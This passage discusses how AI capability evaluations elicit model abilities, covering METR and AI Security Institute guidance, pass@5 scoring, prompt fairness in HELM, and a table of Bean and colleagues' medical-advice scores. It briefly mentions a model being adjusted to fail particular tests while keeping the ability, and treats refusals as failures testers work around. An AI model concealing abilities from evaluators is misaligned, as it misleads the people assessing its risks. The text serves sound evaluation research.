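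METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has guidelines for estimating what someone could get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, including fine-tuning. Testers first improve the model and its scaffolding on practice tasks, then sort the failures that remain on the test tasks. They should fix "spurious" failures, or count those runs as successes, because a little training or better software would easily correct them. METR's examples include ethical refusals and handing in an answer without checking it. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix and count against the model.

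METR treats missing knowledge similarly. It counts a failure as spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would supply what the model lacks, such as today's date or how its tools work, and as real if each task would need its own hint. This applies the idea that a prompt is better evidence of a model's ability when it supplies little of the solution.

At the end, the testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR presented all this as reasoned guesswork that it hadn't yet tried in a full evaluation. It also wrote in the accompanying protocol that it was trying not to be overly conservative, so it did not mean to credit models with everything that is conceivably possible.

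The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) is more ambitious, because it is meant to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. But the institute adds that malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much computing they can afford, and whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers. Bean and colleagues' participants found it very hard to judge the answers.

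The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten national and EU bodies including the institute, leaves the choice of searcher to the tester. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always scoring answers in the same way but varying how testers obtain them to suit the purpose of the test. Tests of a customer-service model should use prompts like those its customers write. A tester looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities may keep adjusting the prompts to reduce refusals or misunderstandings, but should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

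Developers also make assumptions when they set test limits and scoring rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's provision on elicitation. One entry describes cybersecurity tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could produce, and tests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons with scores for succeeding at least once in five attempts.

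A score of this kind applies only to users who can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it scores 67%. An expert who can check the answers will succeed that often, but someone who has to pick one blindly will succeed only 20% of the time.

### Whether to credit a model with everything a search can find

METR gives several reasons for testing what a determined searcher could achieve. If someone steals a model's weights or its developer publishes them, other people could fine-tune the model. Even if only the developer has the weights, users may try many more approaches than the testers did. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail particular tests without removing the ability they measure, and a tester who works hard to bring out that ability is more likely to notice.

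The AI Security Institute cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. A tester who tried only ordinary requests might therefore badly underestimate what a hostile expert could do, and nobody can recall published weights once the mistake is discovered.

Others object that the results of a hard search give a misleading picture of ordinary use. A hospital that saw only the figure of 94.9% might conclude that patients could safely diagnose themselves with the models. Sometimes the same objection applies to dangerous abilities. A novice who asks for help with a weapon may be no better than the patients at including every important detail and recognising a good answer. This is a reason to test what novices achieve as well as what experts could do.

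Searching hard for prompts can also make comparisons between models unfair. Harding and Sharadin discuss HELM, a widely used set of tests whose designers, Percy Liang and colleagues, gave every model the same prompts. The designers accepted that prompts written for each model would produce better scores and might change which model did best. But they regarded prompts as part of the user's behaviour, and preferred not to use what they called "model-specific incantations".

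Harding and Sharadin, who would give each model its own best conditions, reply that this confuses what models can do with what their users can do. They are right if we want to know which model is more able, but we still need a fair way to find those conditions. A tester who has worked with one company's models for years will probably find better prompts for them than for a rival's, so the comparison will partly measure the tester's experience. Using the same prompts for every model isn't neutral either, because they may suit one model better than the others.

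We could instead give each model the same amount of searching and computing, but then the result may depend on the amount we choose. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limits on computing changes how able AI agents appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent in tests on seven benchmarks, and that newer models gain disproportionately from higher limits. A new model may therefore look only slightly better than an old one under a tight limit, but much better to a user who lets both run for longer.

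METR (2026) sensibly suggests reporting a score by itself if the tester spent a reasonable amount and spending more hardly changes the score. If spending more changes it a lot, we need a measure that takes the spending into account. The same rule could apply to searching for prompts. A report would need to describe the search if the model does well only under a rare prompt, but not if it does equally well under almost any wording.

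So the choice of searcher depends on how the result will be used. If a single skilled person could cause great harm with an ability, it makes sense to test what such a person could bring out. If the public will rely on a model for advice, a test has to include members of the public. Problems arise when people see a score without being told who or what searched for the prompts, and use it to answer the other question.

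### A score with its searcher attached

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation based on tests of AI models can work only if evaluators make their assumptions explicit. It mainly discusses assumptions about matters such as whether warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability does, but the same argument applies to assumptions about who is searching for prompts.

Bean and colleagues' results show what a report could look like. The task was to name at least one condition that doctors considered relevant to a scenario about everyday illness. The scores are averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, except the figure for the public, which all three groups scored below.

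| Who wrote the prompts | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with the full scenario | One prompt, with no follow-up | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o playing a patient | One conversation | 60.7% |
| Members of the UK public | One conversation of any length | Under 34.5% |
| Doctors | None | Not tested |
| Automated search for better prompts | None | Not tested |

Someone deciding whether to offer the models to patients should look at the score for the public. Someone who wants to know how much medical knowledge the models contain should look at the score for the researchers, and might also ask for an automated search. A report of that search would need to state how many prompts it tried, how much computing it used, and whether the scenarios used to choose the best prompt were different from those used for the final score.

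The rows without scores are also useful because they discourage readers from guessing the missing results. Doctors using a model may not do as well as the model alone, even though they know which symptoms matter and can judge its answers. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study of diagnosis in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model by itself.
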